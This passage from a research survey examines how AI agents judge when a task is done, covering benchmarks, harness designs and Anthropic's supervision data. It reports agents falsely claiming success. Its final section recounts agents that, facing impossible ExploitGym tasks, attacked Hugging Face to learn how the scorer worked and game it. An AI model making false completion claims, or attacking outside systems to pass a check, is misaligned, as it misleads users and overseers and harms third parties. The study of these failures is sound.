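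Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, tested a newer judge with more evidence. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read whole runs of agents using desktop software, including the screenshots, and decide which subgoals on a list each agent had completed. It agreed with human annotators on 94.1 percent of subgoals, close to the 95.6 percent agreement between people. The model, the screenshots and the specific subgoals all differed from Advani's test, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. Agreement across all subgoals also doesn't show how the judge would do on false successes alone.

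### Reaching a goal without recognizing it

An agent can also finish a task and fail to notice. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured agents' ability to recognize completion separately from their ability to do the task. Their agents moved through simulated houses, saw only a first-person view, and received no signal that an action had worked. Each agent had to end with a report, such as "success", or "on" if asked whether a lamp was on. The researchers recorded how often the world was in the required state at the end, and how often the agent had also reported it correctly.

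| Model | Required state reached | Reached and correctly reported | Most common reporting error, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | False report, 24.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | False report, 37.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | No report, 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | False report, 69.9% |

Doubao and InternVL reached the required state about equally often, but Doubao finished with a correct report more than twice as often. InternVL reached that state in 399 of the 1,000 runs but ran out of steps without reporting in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around the house. Claude rarely failed to report success after reaching the state, but only because it reported success so readily. Across the ten models in the main analysis, 65 to 88 percent of false reports of success came when the agent had made no measurable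 progress.

To see whether trouble with moving and handling objects explained these errors, Chen and colleagues then told the agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. Gemini's rate of correct finishes rose by 13 percentage points. InternVL ran into far fewer obstacles, but its rate rose by only 1.5 points. Claude's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but it ran out of steps more often, and its rate of correct finishes rose by only 0.9 points. Better control of the robot therefore doesn't by itself enable a model to judge when to stop.

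The scoring rule also sets how likely success must be before an agent should report it. A false report and no report both score zero, so an agent maximizing its score should report success on its last permitted step, however unlikely success is. In a home, a false report that the stove is off can do much more harm than no report. The high rates of false reports may partly reflect a tendency to end with some answer, which Chen and colleagues say they can't distinguish from a real misjudgment of the state.

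### Wrong success claims in robot manipulation

Current models still make wrong claims about whether they have succeeded, though some make few. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs for a simulated two-armed robot to do tasks such as stacking objects or passing them between arms. It tested nine combinations of model and harness, each with three attempts at 25 tasks. An agent could end an attempt by stating whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program then decided whether it had. These are the three best combinations.

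| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 55 of 75 | 37 of 75 | 34 of 75 |
| Failed attempts, agent claimed success | 3 of 20 | 13 of 38 | 11 of 41 |
| Failed attempts, agent admitted failure | 14 of 20 | 14 of 38 | 12 of 41 |
| Failed attempts, no claim | 3 of 20 | 11 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Success claims that were wrong | 3 of 57 | 13 of 49 | 11 of 41 |

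About 5 percent of Astra's success claims were wrong, compared with about 27 percent of Opus 5's in either harness. By the 0.9 standard, a user could accept Astra's success claims on these tasks but not Opus 5's. The counts are small. Astra also ran in a different harness, so this compares complete systems.

Every attempt in the table without a claim ended because the agent hit a limit on tool calls or time. The same happened to Claude Sonnet 5 in 69 of its 75 attempts. An agent stopped this way has made no false claim, but the user doesn't learn whether the job is done. Opus 5 had finished the job in four of its attempts without a claim.

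### Carrying on after the work is done

In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) call stopping before a task is complete "premature termination" and continuing after it is complete a "termination miss". They inserted these and other faults into successful runs to test a diagnostic tool, so their data don't show how often agents make either error on their own.

Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring how many steps agents lose by persisting in ordinary runs. The table shows the average number of steps three models took per subgoal, grouped by outcome.

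| Model | Completed subgoal | Feasible, but never completed | Infeasible | Feasible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 85.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 | 93.1% |

Sonnet 5 spent about four times as many steps as Opus 5 on infeasible subgoals, such as those that require a menu option that doesn't exist. But an agent that gives up quickly may abandon a subgoal it could have reached, because an option hidden in a submenu looks the same as a missing one until the agent finds it. How long the agent should keep looking depends on how much the option matters to the user. The model judge was much worse than people at telling which subgoals were feasible, so the figures for infeasible subgoals may be less reliable than the rest.

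These averages don't separate the steps before completion from those after it. Some of the extra steps may be checks, and Wang and colleagues count unnecessary checks against a model's efficiency. Whether a check is necessary depends on how serious a mistake would be.

### Who chose the criterion

In each of these experiments, the researchers or benchmark designers had already decided what counted as done. The results show how often agents were wrong about whether they had met that criterion. They do not show whether an agent would have picked the criterion a user wanted.

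The difference affects how to interpret some of the errors. Lyu and colleagues didn't tell agents the exact thresholds in the hidden program. Suppose the program requires a block to be within 1 centimetre of a mark, and an agent leaves it 2 centimetres away and claims success. The agent may have misjudged the distance, or judged it correctly and considered 2 centimetres close enough. The claim counts as wrong in either case. In six failed attempts across the nine combinations, the only unmet condition concerned the robot's gripper at the end, which might not matter to someone who just wanted the object moved.

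In the desktop tasks, a language model drafted the subgoals, and people checked and corrected them. Annotators then agreed almost perfectly on which subgoals an agent had completed, but because they all worked from the same list, their agreement doesn't show that these were the right subgoals to judge by.

Changing the criterion can also turn successes into failures. Tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, judges a run by the final state of the database. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues which found that between 27 and 78 percent of the runs tau-bench counted as successes contained a breach of procedure, such as skipping a required policy check. The company's auditor may consider such a run unfinished even if a customer who only wants the refund considers it finished.

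To study how agents choose a criterion for "finished", researchers would have to leave the criterion open. They could give agents three versions of the Phoenix bug: one mentions a planned route from Tucson, one mentions that the company will replace the website next week, and one mentions neither. They would then record which of the three changes each agent calls finished. An agent that stops once both tests pass in all three versions would be ignoring the company's plans. If it stops there only when nobody has mentioned Tucson, the version that mentions neither plan shows its default, and the company could say whether it would have made the same choice.

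## Reports from agents in use

In the benchmarks, someone defined "finished" before the agent started. A person who types one sentence into a coding agent has usually decided much less, so most of the subgoals and their tests have to come from elsewhere. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described how its engineers arranged for these subgoals and tests in coding runs that last for hours, and has published data on how customers supervise its agents. Such reports can show that a choice was left open and who made it, but they are weaker evidence of how common such choices are or what an agent would have preferred under different instructions.

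### Two hundred features from one request

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a post from November 2025, describes two ways the company's agents failed when given only a request such as "build a clone of claude.ai", Anthropic's chat website. The agents worked in sessions, each of which began with no memory of the ones before it. Some agents tried to build everything at once and filled their context window halfway through. In other cases, an agent in a later session saw that earlier sessions had made progress and declared the job done.

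Anthropic's remedy was to use the first session as an "initializer agent", which expanded the request into a file of over 200 features and marked them all as failing so that later sessions could see what remained. In one entry, the feature is that the "New Chat" button creates a fresh conversation. Its test has five steps: go to the main screen, click the button, and check that a new conversation exists, that the chat area shows a welcome state, and that the conversation appears in the sidebar. Each entry therefore contains both a subgoal and a completion criterion.

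A request for a clone settles many of these details, because anyone can open claude.ai and see whether a new conversation appears in the sidebar. But it doesn't settle how many of the site's features the copy needs. A student building a clone for practice might be happy with 20, while a company replacing the site might want all of them. A page from AI Engineer (2026) about a talk on this method also gives the example of a request for a browser. That request settles even less, because there is no single original to copy.

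The length of the feature list affects how much the agent must build before every feature passes, and the harness author can change it while the user's request stays the same. The instructions for *autonomous coding*, a software package with the same two-agent design, describe the 200 features as a parameter in the initializer's prompt, which users can lower to between 20 and 50 for a quicker demonstration.

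### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of a newer harness with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. A generator writes the program in stages called sprints. An evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would and grades each sprint.

The engineer tested the harness with a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games, with a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that make up a game), behaviours for the game's characters and objects, and a playable test mode. The planner turned this request into 16 features over ten sprints.

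| Item | Who decided | How |
|---|---|---|
| Level editor, sprite editor, behaviours, test mode | User | Named them in the request |
| Some kind of AI feature | Harness author | Told the planner to look for chances to add AI |
| AI tools for drawing sprites and designing levels | Planner | Chose them under that instruction |
| Sound effects, music and shareable links | Planner | Chose them under an instruction to be ambitious about scope |
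| 27 tests in the sprint for the level editor | Generator and evaluator | Agreed on them before the generator wrote any code |
| The lowest acceptable grade | Harness author | Set a threshold for each criterion |

The AI tools sped up the engineer's work. A teacher whose pupils aren't allowed to use AI might prefer a game maker without them, but the planner couldn't learn that from the one-sentence request. The finished program came with Claude built in, and Anthropic sells access to Claude, so the instruction to add AI also suits the company's commercial interests. In this test the same engineer wrote the request and the harness, so the user and the harness author couldn't disagree. Other people using the harness would get AI features by default, whether or not they knew about the instruction.

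The generator and evaluator wrote a "sprint contract" that defined what counted as done. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, the evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. The engineer added this step because the specification was deliberately general. If the planner had fixed the technical details at the start, any mistakes could have spread through the rest of the work.

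Two agents may agree on a contract whose terms the user would not accept. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so they could share a blind spot. In the finished game maker, users had to create sprites and characters before filling a level, but nothing on the screen made this clear. A single agent working from the same request had left the same gap. The engineer attributed it to the underlying model's weak intuition about products.

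The harness still produced a much better result, though it cost more than 20 times as much. The engineer could play the harness's game, while in the single agent's version the characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls. The person who built the harness judged the results and compared only one run of each, so the comparison gives little idea of how often the extra spending would be worthwhile.

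### What the evaluator scores

The engineer had first tried separating the generator from the evaluator on web page design, where agents tended to praise their own mediocre work. The evaluator graded each page on four criteria:

- Design quality is whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with a distinct mood.
- Originality is whether the page shows deliberate choices. Purple gradients over white cards, which the engineer considered a telltale sign of AI, fail this test.
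- Craft covers technical basics such as spacing and contrast.
- Functionality is whether people can understand the page and complete their tasks.

The engineer gave more weight to design quality and originality because Claude already did well on the other two criteria. That is a good reason if the aim is to improve on Claude's default output, but someone commissioning a page may have different priorities.

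| | Design quality | Originality | Craft | Functionality | Total with equal weights | Total with the first two doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain page | 6 | 5 | 9 | 9 | **29** | 40 |
| Unusual page | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 27 | **42** |

If the first two criteria each have weight *w* and the others have weight 1, the unusual page totals 15*w* + 12 and the other page totals 11*w* + 18, so the unusual page wins when *w* is above 1.5. A gallery promoting an exhibition might choose a higher weight, and a bank whose customers need to find the transfer button might choose a lower one.

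In one run, the engineer asked for a website for a Dutch art museum. The ninth version was a polished page with a dark background. The tenth was a three-dimensional room with paintings on the walls, where visitors moved between galleries through doorways instead of scrolling or clicking. The engineer admired this as a creative leap, but a visitor who only wanted the opening hours might have preferred the ninth version.

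The engineer calibrated the evaluator with sample pages and detailed scores so that its judgments would match the engineer's own preferences. Scores generally rose from one version to the next, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last. The wording of the criteria also had effects the engineer hadn't fully anticipated. For example, stating that the best designs were "museum quality" pushed the pages towards a similar look.

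For complete programs, the criteria were product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each had a minimum grade, and a sprint failed if any grade fell below it. So excellent functionality couldn't make up for poor visual design, as it could in a weighted total. A user who wants a private tool for one afternoon might accept an ugly program, but the harness would send it back for more work.

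At first, the evaluator found real problems but decided they weren't serious and approved the work. The engineer repeatedly checked its logs for judgments that differed from the engineer's own and rewrote its prompt to correct them. Some corrections concerned facts, since the evaluator also tested superficially and missed bugs. Others replaced the model's standard for how serious a known bug must be before the work fails with the engineer's standard. Rudner described this kind of decision in science.

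In a later test, the request was for a "fully featured" music production program. The evaluator objected that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't capture sound. Most users would agree that those features were unfinished. The evaluator also objected that effects had numeric sliders instead of graphs. Some musicians would be content with sliders, but the evaluator was checking the program against the planner's specification, which went well beyond the one-line request.

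### Assumptions that go stale

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that harnesses encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own, and that these can become outdated as models improve. In its example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's engineers called this "context anxiety".

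An agent that stops for this reason is using a completion criterion unrelated to the user's goal. The engineers first had the harness summarize earlier work so that the agent could continue, but this didn't fully solve the problem. They then had the harness clear the context window and start a new agent with written notes from the previous one. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the agent no longer stopped early, and the resets were "dead weight".

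The March account extends this to the division into subtasks. After Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints, and the generator then worked coherently for over two hours. The evaluator checked the program after the generator had built it, instead of grading each sprint. The agents had negotiated a contract before each sprint, so removing the sprints presumably removed the contracts too. The generator could then decide more of the intermediate subgoals without another agent's approval.

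The engineer removed one component of the harness at a time to find out which ones still mattered. An earlier attempt to cut many at once had made the results worse, and the engineer couldn't tell which one was responsible. Removing a single component is similar to deleting an HTN method to see whether any plans disappear. This can identify components that no longer make a difference, but when the result changes, someone has to judge whether it got worse.

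The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator "under-scoped", producing a program with fewer features. That is a fault if the user wants an ambitious program, but fewer features may be better for a user who wants a simple one.

Improving a model can make memory resets unnecessary, but it can't determine how much originality should count relative to ease of use. The engineer gave originality extra weight partly because Claude's designs were bland, and would have less reason to do so if a later model produced original pages by default. The right weight would still depend on the client, since a gallery and a bank would want different pages.

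### How often people approve, interrupt and redirect

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates who makes the decisions when people work with Claude Code. It covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions included what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done. Execution decisions included which files to change and which programming language to use.

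On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. Claude therefore made about 30 percent of the planning decisions, which include completion criteria, though the study doesn't give a separate figure for those criteria. The two categories don't separate value judgments from technical ones. The choice of programming language counts as execution, but a company may care about it because its own staff have to maintain the program. The model could list only the decisions it recognized in the record, so an alternative that neither the user nor Claude thought of would probably not appear.

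Claude tended to take more actions between user messages when users left more of the planning to it. It took about 16 in sessions where it made over 80 percent of the planning decisions, compared with about eight in sessions where users made over 80 percent of the execution decisions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced users. Anthropic attributes both changes to people moving from checking each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start, or may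 be giving it harder tasks.

The study also used Claude to sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions by people and 500,000 turns that Claude ended itself. These are the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
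| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude's most common reason for stopping was to offer users a choice, and Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But the 35 percent is a share of stops, so it leaves out the choices Claude settled without asking. The figures on interruptions have a similar limit, because a user who doesn't notice a choice has no reason to interrupt.

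People seem to examine plans more critically than individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3 percent of its requests for permission to act. Part of the gap arises because many permission requests concern safe, routine commands. Users often wanted something other than the plan they were shown, but the rejection rate doesn't distinguish plans with technical mistakes from plans that reflected preferences the user didn't share.

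Habit also seems to explain some approvals. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product.

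That change took effect on August 14, 2026, when new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans began using the automated check by default. It reviews each action and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. Installing one of two equally sound databases would normally pass, even if the user would have preferred the other. The February figures on manual approval describe users who had to turn it off themselves, so they are a poor guide to what people do under the new default.

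### A subgoal nobody set

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer-security tasks with an automatic scorer, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Nobody had given them that subgoal. Many of them had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI hadn't included this check. So a false belief about the completion criterion helped produce the subgoal. Agents also recognized that the attack was outside their assigned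 tasks, so they weren't just choosing among acceptable plans. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains in a summary with the same title that they inferred the motives from the agents' written reasoning. Some agents gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks. To analyse about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Because they studied only agents that had joined in unsanctioned communication, their data can't show how often an agent with an impossible task would form such a subgoal, or whether these agents would have reported the task as impossible if they had expected credit for doing so.
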